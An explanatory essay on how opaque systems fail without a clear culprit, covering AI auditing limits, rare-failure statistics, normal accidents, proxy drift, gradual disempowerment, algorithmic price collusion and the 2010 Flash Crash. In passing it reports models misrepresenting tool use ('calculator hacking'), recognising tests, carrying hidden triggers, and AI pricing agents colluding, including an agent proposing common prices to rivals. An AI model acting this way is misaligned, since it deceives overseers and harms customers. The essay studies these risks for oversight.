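# How opaque large-scale systems go wrong with no one at fault, and how people try to see inside them

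## What makes a system impossible to inspect

An opaque system is one whose behaviour people cannot follow step by step, even when they own it and hold its records. Examples include electronic stock markets, the programs that rank social media posts, and the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that run these systems usually keep detailed records and can often replay what happened, order by order or number by number. Explaining why it happened and predicting what the system will do next are much harder. Engineers, regulators and academic researchers inspect opaque systems using a range of methods, some from medical statistics and software testing, others new.

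A system is harder to inspect when the inspector doesn't know which fault to look for. A bank that worries about one kind of card fraud can write a test for it, run the test on every payment and count the hits. Without a known fault to test for, an inspector has to search the system's behaviour more broadly. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, met this problem with its model GPT-5.1. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI was not tracking this fault, which its researchers call "calculator hacking", so its routine counts of misbehaviour did not include it.

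### Secrecy, skill and scale

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) identifies three reasons people cannot see into systems such as spam filters, search engines and credit scoring. A company may keep its system secret. The person looking may lack the technical training to read it. Or the system may use machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from data, at a scale and in a mathematical form that do not match the way people reason. A court order can overcome secrecy, and hiring an expert can make up for a lack of training. Neither helps much with the third problem, because even an expert with full access does not reason the way the program does.

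The philosopher Paul Humphreys had described this condition earlier, for computer simulations in science. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if that person does not know every element of it that matters for trusting the result. The process is "essentially" opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible, so that no amount of study would help. In a large scientific project, people can divide the work so that somebody has checked each part, even if no single member understands the whole. Most simulations, however, run through too many steps too quickly for any group of people to check them all. Humphreys borrows an image from the physicist Steven Weinberg, in which a computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape",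 and the reader would still have to find the temperature or the turbulence in it.

*Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (Alvarado, 2021) argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from anybody's limitations. If so, a more capable inspector might not see any more. The blog Crooked Timber (2026) points out that people have always lived with processes, including their own brains, whose start and end they could see but whose middle they could not. Societies mostly manage these processes by means other than inspection.

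### Every number and no reason

Language models show the mismatch clearly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) contrasts them with Microsoft Word, which follows instructions that engineers wrote. If Word misplaces a margin, a programmer can look for the responsible lines of code. To build a language model, engineers instead set up a neural network, a large web of simple arithmetic units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are called parameters, and the largest models have trillions of them. At the start they are random and the output is gibberish. During training, the network predicts the next word of a text, a program compares the prediction with the real word, and every parameter shifts slightly in the direction that would have made the real word more likely. After many repetitions, the network writes fluently. Further training then rewards the kinds of answer that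 people or grading programs prefer. Engineers choose the data, the layout of the network and the scoring, but the training process sets the parameters.

A neuron is a single unit of the network. It takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a parameter, adds up the results, makes a small adjustment and passes on one number, called its activation. The parameters stay the same from one conversation to the next, while the activations change with every input. Anyone who has the model can record all the activations, and can also switch a neuron off or force it on and watch what changes.

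A model's arithmetic is visible, but it doesn't show why the model gave a particular answer. If a model gives a user the wrong dose of a medicine, the record of that answer contains billions of correct multiplications, with nothing to mark where the model confused two drugs. Looking at individual neurons doesn't settle it either, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated subjects. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" in an essay that Axios quotes.

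Calling a model a "black box" can mean that nobody can look inside it or that nobody has finished understanding what is there. The independent researcher James Henry separates these claims in a blog post (*The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, 2026). Only outsiders without the parameters are unable to look. Henry compares the model to a worm with 302 neurons. Biologists have had the worm's complete wiring diagram since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does. The comparison is less reassuring than Henry intends. If four decades with a full map of 302 neurons have not settled how they work, a full map of a language model will not quickly explain the model, even though experiments on a model are far easier than experiments on a worm.

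Two newer developments change what there is to inspect. Many models now write out a chain of thought, reasoning text that comes before the answer or action. Many also work as agents, taking actions over many steps, such as running programs or editing files. Williams and colleagues note that a single agent run can involve hundreds of calls to outside tools, many of which change the environment for the next step. Inspectors therefore have far more to check than in a single chat reply. The chain of thought helps because it is in ordinary language, and the OpenAI researchers rely on it to detect deception. But it is text the model generates, not a log of its computation, and the researchers warn that future models may reason less legibly, leave out key steps or learn to obscure their intent.

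### Inspection from outside and from inside

With a black-box method, an inspector uses only a system's inputs and outputs. With a white-box method, the inspector reads or changes its internal workings. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) add grey-box access, where the inspector sees some internal numbers, and "outside-the-box" access to materials such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

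*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should be allowed at least black-box testing, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system and works whatever is inside. An auditor can also repeat a question as often as needed. But Casper and colleagues point out that there are far too many possible inputs to cover, so auditors rely on hunches about which ones matter. They can then miss a backdoor, a hidden fault that only a particular trigger sets off. They also can't tell whether the model itself declined a dangerous request or a separate filter blocked it, which matters if someone later removes the filter.

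With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards failure instead of trying inputs one after another. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether a dormant ability comes back, or study the activations directly. Few outsiders get this access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), third parties often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion, although government testing institutes in the United States and Britain have had deeper access. An outside auditor therefore usually has to deal with secrecy as well as the mismatch of scale.

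### What a clean record can establish

Suppose a model fails on a fraction $p$ of conversations, and a tester tries $n$ independent ones. The chance that the model fails on none of them is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives roughly $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were higher than that, the tester would see no failures less than 5% of the time. So after $n$ tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about $3/n$.

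The rule is familiar in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons when some were reporting no complications from keyhole operations. After three hundred operations without an injury, the true injury rate could still be one in a hundred.

By the same calculation, a chatbot that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still fail up to 0.03% of the time, or 30,000 times a day across 100 million daily conversations. That is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. But lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 300 million tests without a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that typical test sets have hundreds to thousands of questions, while models in use get billions a day.

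Jones and colleagues estimate rare risks by getting more information from each test. A question that drew a harmless answer may still have had, say, a one-in-a-thousand chance of drawing a harmful one, which can be measured. The highest chances in a sample rise in a regular pattern as the sample grows, so they extrapolate from the ten riskiest questions. When they extrapolated from 900 questions to 90,000, their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. The method is useful but rough, and it only works if testers have named the bad behaviour beforehand.

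The OpenAI study estimated how common a fault missing from its list could be without being noticed. It assumed that the audit would recognise any new fault that appeared at least ten times, and it allowed for up to ten such faults. With about 700,000 samples of real ChatGPT use, the threshold was 0.00286%. For a known fault with no hits in the same sample, the $3/n$ rule gives about 0.0004%. Not knowing what to look for therefore made the threshold nearly seven times higher. At 100 million conversations a day, some 2,900 daily cases of an unlisted fault could go unnoticed. The estimate depends on ten appearances being enough, and the evidence for the audit's sensitivity is that it would have caught calculator hacking, a single and fairly common fault.

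All these figures hold only if the tests resemble real use, which they often do not. Williams and colleagues criticise standard safety tests as too narrow and skewed towards unusually hard or hostile requests. Such tests are also easy to recognise. When the researchers had a model sort transcripts into tests and real conversations, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real ones. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The researchers instead took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and had the new model write the next reply. Most of their forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. For GPT-5.4, though, they forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, apparently because the simulated set-up differed from the real one.

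Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how badly a mismatch between testing and real use can mislead. In one example, a self-driving car meets snow in one test drive out of 100,000. There is then about a 90% chance that 10,000 drives include no snow, in which case a car that crashes in snow has the same record as one that copes with it. The $3/n$ bound still holds for the test roads, but it doesn't apply where it snows on most days. Srivastava also proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a builder could hide a trigger that no feasible amount of outside questioning would reveal. White-box inspection does better in this analysis, but the theorem assumes that the inspector has samples from real use, which the black-box tester lacks, and a probe that detects the trigger better than chance.

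### Situations that nobody tested

Some writers go further and hold that no number of tests could ever prove a system safe. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) argues this from logic. One bad input proves that a program has a flaw, but safety is a claim about every possible input, so no finite list of passed tests can prove it. (In logicians' notation, $\Pi_1$ marks "every" claims and $\Sigma_1$ marks "some" claims.) A better attacker finds more of the existing flaws within a given budget, but finding none still does not prove that none exist.

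*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) constructs a program that counts down from some number before performing a forbidden operation. If the tester watches for 1,000 steps, a countdown from 500 delays the operation until step 1,003. A long enough countdown can outlast any time limit. The philosopher Marcus Arvan applies the same idea to language models in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Scientific American, 2025). A model that has learned to tell the truth and a model that has learned to tell the truth until a certain date behave identically up to that date. Arvan concludes that neither tests nor studies of a model's internals can reliably tell them apart in time.

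The logic is hard to fault, but it applies to far more than AI. Fifty years of traffic over a bridge are equally consistent with the bridge continuing to stand and with it collapsing next week, yet nobody closes bridges for that reason. Engineers in every field work from incomplete tests and add safety margins, back-up systems and ways to shut things down. Drug regulators approve a medicine after trials on a limited number of patients, then keep collecting reports of side effects. Axios reports that AI companies argue similarly that one need not fully understand a technology to tame or trust it. Arvan also allows that policing and incentives could produce adequate behaviour in AI, as they do in people.

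The reply is weaker for language models than for bridges. Mechanics gives an engineer reasons to expect that a beam which held ten tonnes yesterday will hold them tomorrow, but no comparable theory connects a model's tested answers with its untested ones. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which a beam cannot do. A formal proof of safety would cover every input, but Kang and Kim add that it moves the remaining risk elsewhere without removing it. For a chatbot, such a proof would also need a formal definition of a harmful answer, and there is no agreed one. That leaves Srivastava's recommended combination of limits in the system's design, guarantees from training, white-box methods, and monitoring after release. Monitoring only helps if people notice a failure and can step in before the damage spreads.

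## How a system can drift when no part of it is at fault

After an accident, investigators usually look for a broken part or a careless person. Sometimes they find neither, or only faults too small to explain the damage. A system drifts when it moves toward an outcome that nobody intended. Drift can begin when small failures combine, when a measurable target no longer matches the aim behind it, when competition favours whatever performs best, or when many people rely on one component and its errors affect them all at once.

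### Small failures that combine

On 28 March 1979, trouble in the water-purifying equipment at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stopped the pumps that fed the steam generators. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left their valves closed two days earlier. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened as it should have, then stuck open. In the control room, the valve's indicator light went out. The operators thought this meant the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the electrical signal to open it had stopped. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Other instruments led the operators to believe that the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

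The sociologist Charles Perrow built a general theory on this accident in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that such accidents are unavoidable in the long run in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, parts are linked so directly that a disturbance spreads before anyone can step in. A university is complex, but a problem in one department can wait a few days, while a dam is tightly coupled but holds back water whose behavior people understand. A nuclear plant has both properties, so its operators can't tell what is happening and have no time to find out. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, even if they rarely occur.

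Adding safety devices doesn't necessarily help, since each is another part that can interact with the others. Perrow also saw a dilemma for managers, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict procedures and central command. He thought no organisation could provide both at once.

A group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, responded by studying organisations that seemed to avoid serious accidents in dangerous work. On an aircraft carrier, jets take off and land at short intervals on a crowded deck, close to fuel and weapons, and the crew is young with high turnover. Perrow's theory would predict frequent disasters, but serious accidents were rare. The researchers found that several people watched each landing, that even junior sailors could halt it, and that when the pace rose, authority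 passed from the senior officer to whoever knew the problem best. Crews also practised constantly and reported their own mistakes without fear of punishment. Researchers call groups like these high-reliability organisations.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the records of American nuclear weapons, which had never gone off by accident. The records described many near misses, some caused by safety equipment. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota saw an intruder, probably a bear, climbing a fence. He shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the warning into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer stopped them on the runway. Sagan concluded that luck had played a larger part in the clean record than the optimists allowed.

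Still, the carrier crews show that organisation can lower the risk a good deal. But their methods depend on people who can see each other's work and have a few seconds to wave off a plane. In a market where programs trade in thousandths of a second, nobody has time to step in, so a way to halt trading has to be built in beforehand.

### A target that parts from its aim

A system can go wrong without any component failing if it is working toward the wrong target. People who run large systems usually can't measure what they want, so they choose a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as clicks, reported crimes or quarterly profit. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano contrasts persuading a person with helping the person find out what is true. People can get better at persuasion by trying many messages and keeping those that work, but they can't learn to help this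 way because no quick measurement shows whether they helped.

The gap between the chosen option's score and its true value grows as the search covers more options. Suppose each option's measured score is $M = V + E$, where $V$ is its true value and $E$ is an error independent of $V$. Both follow bell curves centered on zero with the same spread. On average, half of a high score is then true value and half is error. The best-scoring of ten options will have a score of about 2.2 (in standard deviations of $V$), of which about 1.1 is true value. The best-scoring of a thousand will have a score of about 4.6, of which about 2.3 is true value. The larger search finds a better option on average, but the score overstates that option's value by about twice as much.

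That case is harmless because nothing in it raises the score at the expense of the aim. Now suppose a police force wants fewer complaints. An hour of patrolling prevents one crime and so one complaint, while an hour spent making the complaints form harder to find prevents five complaints. If managers reward the force only for reducing complaints, hours shift from patrols to the form, and crime rises even as complaints fall. The officers who redesigned the form may have thought they were cutting paperwork.

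Christiano expects that for a while people will notice such failures and fix them with better proxies and extra rules. As the system grows more complicated, finding these fixes also takes trial and error, which requires another proxy. Meanwhile, companies still report profits and citizens still report feeling safe. Christiano writes that there "may not be any discrete point" at which people agree that things have gone wrong.

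The essay is a forecast, and its weakest assumption is that people can't use the new tools to repair the damage. Carl Shulman, replying under Christiano's post, thought the halfway state was unstable. He argued that people with fairly trustworthy AI would immediately use it to build more trustworthy AI and to undo things like click-driven manipulation, while people who had lost that power would soon lose the rest. Christiano agreed that people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Shulman's objection is strongest where the people harmed by a proxy also control it, which isn't true of a complainant who can't find the form and has no say in the force's targets.

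### Competition that keeps whatever performs

Competition can make a system drift even if nobody sets a target. Companies try different ways of working, and those that earn more grow or get copied. The side effects of their methods spread too, even if nobody wanted them. A manager who dislikes a profitable method can reject it, but then loses customers to a rival that uses it.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work more cheaply, a company that keeps its staff falls behind. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, and people whose culture comes mostly from machines may find it harder to organise against these changes. Each loss of influence makes the others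 harder to resist. No AI system has to seize power for this to happen, and they argue that making each system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story includes only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies also react to change through strikes, votes, boycotts and panic, often before the change arrives, because people act on what they expect. Jedlička thinks history makes a slide toward catastrophe without serious opposition implausible, and expects conflict that could redirect or reverse it.

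Another critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), accepts much of the mechanism but disputes that everyone would lose power. If wages vanish, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Heads of government and of AI companies would have honest AI advisers to warn them, and there are few enough of these leaders that they could strike a deal. It is therefore more likely that a few people would gain extreme power. The critique guesses that everyone losing power while AI is otherwise under control is about ten times less likely than either that outcome or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims.

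Defenders of the hypothesis answer that ownership depends on the state enforcing it, and that people can keep formal power after losing real control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has no say in how ministers spend it. The example is weaker than it looks, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war, a beheading and a deposition, all of which were obvious at the time. The critics make a good case that some people would keep control. But a world in which a few owners hold all the power would still be very bad for everyone else, even if those owners had not planned it.

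### Many users, one component

When many people depend on the same component, they also share its mistakes. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one blight can destroy. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights in several countries, even though each airline had made a reasonable decision to buy the software.

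The damage can also be much less visible. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject one good applicant in ten. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same screening program, the chance is one in ten. An auditor who checked each employer separately would find a 10% error rate in either case and miss the difference. The auditor would have to follow applicants across employers to see it.

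A shared program can lead to worse results even when it is more accurate. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), using a model in which two firms hire in turn from the same pool. If both use the same ranking, the second firm gets the runner-up on a list whose errors have already shaped the first choice. A separate ranking would give it a fresh judgement of the remaining candidates. Each firm may still do better by choosing the more accurate program, whatever the other does, but the pair makes worse hires overall when both choose it, and neither firm can fix this alone.

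### Two programs that learned to keep prices high

These mechanisms are hard to isolate in the real world, where many things change at once. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) produced an unintended outcome under laboratory conditions and then examined how it worked. Economists had long worried that pricing software might learn to collude, keeping prices high by rewarding rivals that do the same and retaliating against those that don't. Competition law mostly targets agreements between people, so software that colluded without one could escape it.

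The researchers simulated a market with two firms whose similar products cost the same to make. In each period, a separate program set each firm's price, both at the same time, and customers divided their purchases according to the prices. The programs chose from 15 price levels, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the price a monopolist would charge. The margin over cost was about 47% at the competitive price and about twice that at the monopoly price. The programs started with no knowledge of the market and could not exchange messages. Each received as input the two prices from the previous period and its own profit.

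The programs used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each kept a table with a row for every pair of prices the two firms might have charged last time (15 × 15 = 225) and a column for each of the 15 prices it could charge next. Every cell held an estimate $Q$ of the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. After each period, the program updated the one cell it had just used:

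$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s$ is the pair of prices from the previous period, $a$ is the price the program chose, $\pi$ is the profit it earned and $s'$ is the new pair of prices. $\delta$ sets how much future profit counts, and $\alpha$ sets how far a new result shifts the old estimate. To fill in the table, the programs at first chose prices at random. The chance of a random choice after $t$ periods was $e^{-\beta t}$. In the main experiment, where $\beta$ was four millionths, that chance was 67% after 100,000 periods and under 2% after a million. A run ended once neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods.

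To measure the result, the researchers compared each firm's average profit at the end, $\bar\pi$, with its profit under competition, $\pi^N$, and under monopoly, $\pi^M$:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

$\Delta$ is 0 under full competition and 1 when the two firms earn as much as if a single owner ran both. The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, with 1,000 runs each. The average $\Delta$ was between 70% and 90% for every combination, and 85% in the main experiment. At 85%, a firm that would earn €100 under competition and €150 under monopoly earns about €142.

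High prices alone don't prove collusion, since a program that has learned badly may also charge too much. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier simulation in which programs restricted output, which raised prices, even when they had no memory and so could not retaliate. In their own market, they removed the conditions that collusion needs. Without memory, the programs priced close to the competitive level. When the researchers cut the weight on future profit to 0.35, $\Delta$ fell to 16%, and about 12 points of that could come from the coarse price grid alone.

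In the most informative test, the researchers waited until two programs had settled, then forced one to undercut the other for a single period before letting both run as before. In the next period, the other program cut its price, and a short price war followed. Prices usually returned to the old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the firm that undercut ended up with less profit than if it had kept its price. For example, where both firms had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54 after the cut, whether the cut had been large or small. The undercutting firm lost 3% to 4% of its long-run profit.

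After a slight undercut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again. This rules out the possibility that prices were simply returning to their earlier level, because they would then have started rising at once. The further drop makes sense as part of a punishment.

Calvano and colleagues could see every number in both programs. They knew what each would charge in all 225 situations, but still found the strategies hard to describe. The details varied between runs because chance events gave each pair of programs a different history, and averaging over many runs gave an almost flat result that hid the pattern. They learned more by changing one price and watching what followed than by reading the tables. An outsider could run a similar test without seeing inside the programs, if given the programs and a simulated market to try them in.

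### From the simulation to the petrol station

The obvious objection is that the programs learn too slowly. With typical settings, they needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. A real firm would have lost a lot of money on random prices and given up long before then. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits began to rise much earlier and that firms could train their programs in simulation first. But when they paired trained programs with new partners, $\Delta$ fell from 85% to about 20%, because each pair had worked out its own way of coordinating. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original time. So training in advance helps, but programs still need time to learn to collude with new partners.

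Language models remove most of this difficulty because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had them set prices in the same kind of market. They instructed each model in everyday language to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion, price wars, or that the competitor was also a computer. Prices rose quickly above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected the results. Repeating the importance of long-run profit led to profits near those of a monopoly, while mentioning that charging less could increase sales led to lower prices, though still above the competitive level. The results held in a later check with OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

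Fish and colleagues could also read the models' chains of thought, which a table of numbers lacks. The models that charged more wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulation, replaced a model's latest reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars from another run, and let the simulation continue. Prices rose substantially. The written reasoning about price wars is therefore part of the cause of the higher prices, although the researchers can't say what in the models' training produced it.

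Models that can talk to each other may leave clearer evidence of price coordination. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the testing company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents in a simulated vending business, and later wrote that "my pricing coordination worked". An investigator can search messages for such an offer, but there was none in the experiments by Calvano and by Fish.

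Collusion may be fragile even without the problem of speed. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers in a similar simulated market, mostly using the open model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and "short-sighted" agents to maximise it over a short one.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
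| --- | --- |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on rivals' prices, one with less | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

When the models were unequal, the larger one surprisingly set a high price and the smaller one followed, so their difference in ability made them leader and follower and didn't stop them from coordinating. Most other differences helped customers. But Fish and colleagues found that prices stayed high when firms used different kinds of pricing program, so it is still unclear how much variety protects customers. It probably depends on the programs. If similar programs do collude more easily, monoculture makes this problem worse as well.

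German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017, provide evidence from a real market. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of the stations that used the software, so they looked for stations whose pricing behaviour changed abruptly around that time. Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't, so they used decisions at brand headquarters, which depend less on conditions at any one station, to isolate the software's effect. In an earlier version, Assad's 2020 working paper, margins rose by 9% at stations with competitors nearby and did not rise at those without. In places with exactly two stations, margins stayed the same if only one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did.

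One would expect this pattern if the software weakened competition, since a lone station has no rival to coordinate with. But the researchers observed only prices, not the software itself. A program that matches every price cut within minutes, without learning anything, could also make undercutting pointless. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, say only that adoption "may have softened competition". Drivers paid more in either case. The study supports the laboratory results on what happens to prices but doesn't show how it happens.

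### Whether "no bad actor" is true

Suppose a driver in one of those towns wants to know who raised the price. The station manager bought a program that other stations also used. The supplier wrote it to improve margins, and the programmer never told it to collude. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson called this difficulty "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. So many people contribute to a decision that nobody seems responsible for it, even when the result is plainly bad. Thompson argued that officials are still answerable for what they personally did or failed to do, including failing to repair a process they knew produced bad results.

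Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's *TASRA* (2023) classifies the ways AI could harm whole societies by who is accountable. It starts with the same difficulty, which it calls "diffusion of responsibility", where many parties build or use the technology and none is clearly in charge of the result. It lists this separately from harm that developers foresee and ignore, and from deliberate misuse by criminals or states. The division is useful because the remedies differ. A prosecutor can pursue a criminal, but correcting diffuse harm requires authority over the whole system, and often no one has it.

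The economist Dan Davies argues that organisations also create this situation, sometimes on purpose. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), he calls an arrangement an "accountability sink" if it breaks the link between the people a decision affects and anyone able to change it. In one of his examples, 440 squirrels arrived at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in 1999 without the right papers. Government rules required the airline KLM to destroy them, and its staff put them through a shredder. KLM later apologised and called what it had done unethical. The staff had followed a procedure that was not written with such a case in mind. An automated system is an effective accountability sink because the clerk can truthfully say that the computer decided.

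A good objection to the idea that systems can fail with no one at fault is that people chose the proxy, the speed, and which records to keep. At Three Mile Island, a designer had wired the light to the signal instead of the valve. A similar valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. An engineer at the reactors' manufacturer had warned colleagues about it, but the warning never reached the operators in Pennsylvania. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins has argued that the accident was therefore an ordinary management failure and a poor example for Perrow's theory.

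The people who ran the pricing experiments made such choices too. They set the weight on future profit, the wording of the instructions and the access to rivals' prices, and each of these changed what customers paid. Before 2020, a firm could perhaps say it had no idea its software might learn to collude, but a firm buying such software today has had years of published warnings. Daniel Glad, a senior official at the US Justice Department, drew the legal conclusion in a 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote: "'The model did it' is not compliance."

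In many of these failures nobody wanted the result, but it is much rarer that nobody could have prevented it. Hindsight makes failures look easier to prevent than they were, because every large organisation ignores many warnings that come to nothing. Some people also have sensible reasons for withholding information. Fish and colleagues cite a law firm that tells clients not to publish anything about their pricing algorithms, because a regulator might treat it as a signal to competitors. A rule against collusion thus gives companies a reason to hide software that might be colluding. Calvano and colleagues suggest that courts and competition authorities demand the programs and test them in a simulated copy of the market, which they could not do with human sales managers.

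## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed within minutes and recovered almost as fast. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones index of thirty large companies was almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close. Traders were already nervous about Greece's debts, but no news explained such a sudden fall and recovery, which became known as the Flash Crash. Two US regulators investigated: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. They took nearly five months to publish their joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. Economists, prosecutors and the exchange where the crash began have since disputed parts of it.

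### Thirty-six minutes

The crash started in a futures contract called the E-mini, whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. One contract was then worth about $50,000. Investors who own many shares can protect themselves against a fall by selling E-minis, which is quicker than selling the shares. E-minis trade only on one electronic exchange, run by the Chicago company CME.

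At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. Daly's *The Telltale Trade* identifies the firm as Waddell & Reed. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. According to the joint report, the same firm had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, using human traders and programs that also took price and time into account.

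Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and try to hold very little. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold some 2,000 of them from 2:41 through 2:44. The E-mini lost about 3% in those four minutes. Other firms bought the cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

Meanwhile, buyers were running out. Gregg Berman, an SEC adviser who worked on the investigation, later described how investigators had reconstructed this (Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*). In the morning, waiting orders to buy covered about 100,000 contracts. By 2:40 they covered 15,000, and about five minutes later only 1,000. Traders could easily have missed the decline, because the number of orders close to the current price had stayed steady for most of the day.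 Most of the orders that disappeared were at lower prices, and the exchange published only the ten price levels on either side of the last trade.

Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, many of them with each other, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell another 1.7%. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at CME stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

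For many individual shares, the worst came after that. Investigators spent the summer interviewing trading firms, expecting to hear about technical faults at the exchanges, but the firms said they had cut back or stopped trading because they had hit their own risk limits or could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real. Berman was struck that shares in Procter & Gamble, a maker of household goods, were down 23% one minute and 36% the next, and nobody had stepped in to buy them when they looked extraordinarily cheap.

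With so few buyers left, some sales went through at a cent a share. Firms with a formal duty to offer a price had posted bids this low, called stub quotes, without expecting anyone to trade on them. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, but a sale at 59% below the 2:40 price stood. By 3:08, the E-mini was nearly back to its price before the drop.

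### How resale sped up the selling

The selling program used trading volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb. This is usually reasonable, since a busy market tends to have plenty of buyers. A program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume sells 900 contracts if 10,000 traded in that minute, and 4,500 if 50,000 did. But volume also rises when traders who don't want to keep contracts pass the same ones back and forth. If this raises volume from 10,000 to 50,000, the program sells five times as much, even if no new buyers want to hold the contracts.

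The program could also raise the volume that it was following. Suppose other business accounts for $B$ contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands $m$ times within the minute, counting the first sale. If the program sells $S$ contracts a minute, the total volume is $B + mS$, and sales settle where

$$S = 0.09\,(B + mS), \qquad\text{so}\qquad S = \frac{0.09\,B}{1 - 0.09\,m}$$

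With $B$ at 10,000, the program's sales settle at about 990 contracts a minute if each buyer keeps what it buys. If each contract changes hands five times, they settle at about 1,640, and if ten times, at 9,000. Above eleven times, sales grow every minute until the order runs out or somebody stops the program. Real trading is less regular, but the calculation shows why the 9% limit restrained sales much less than it sounds.

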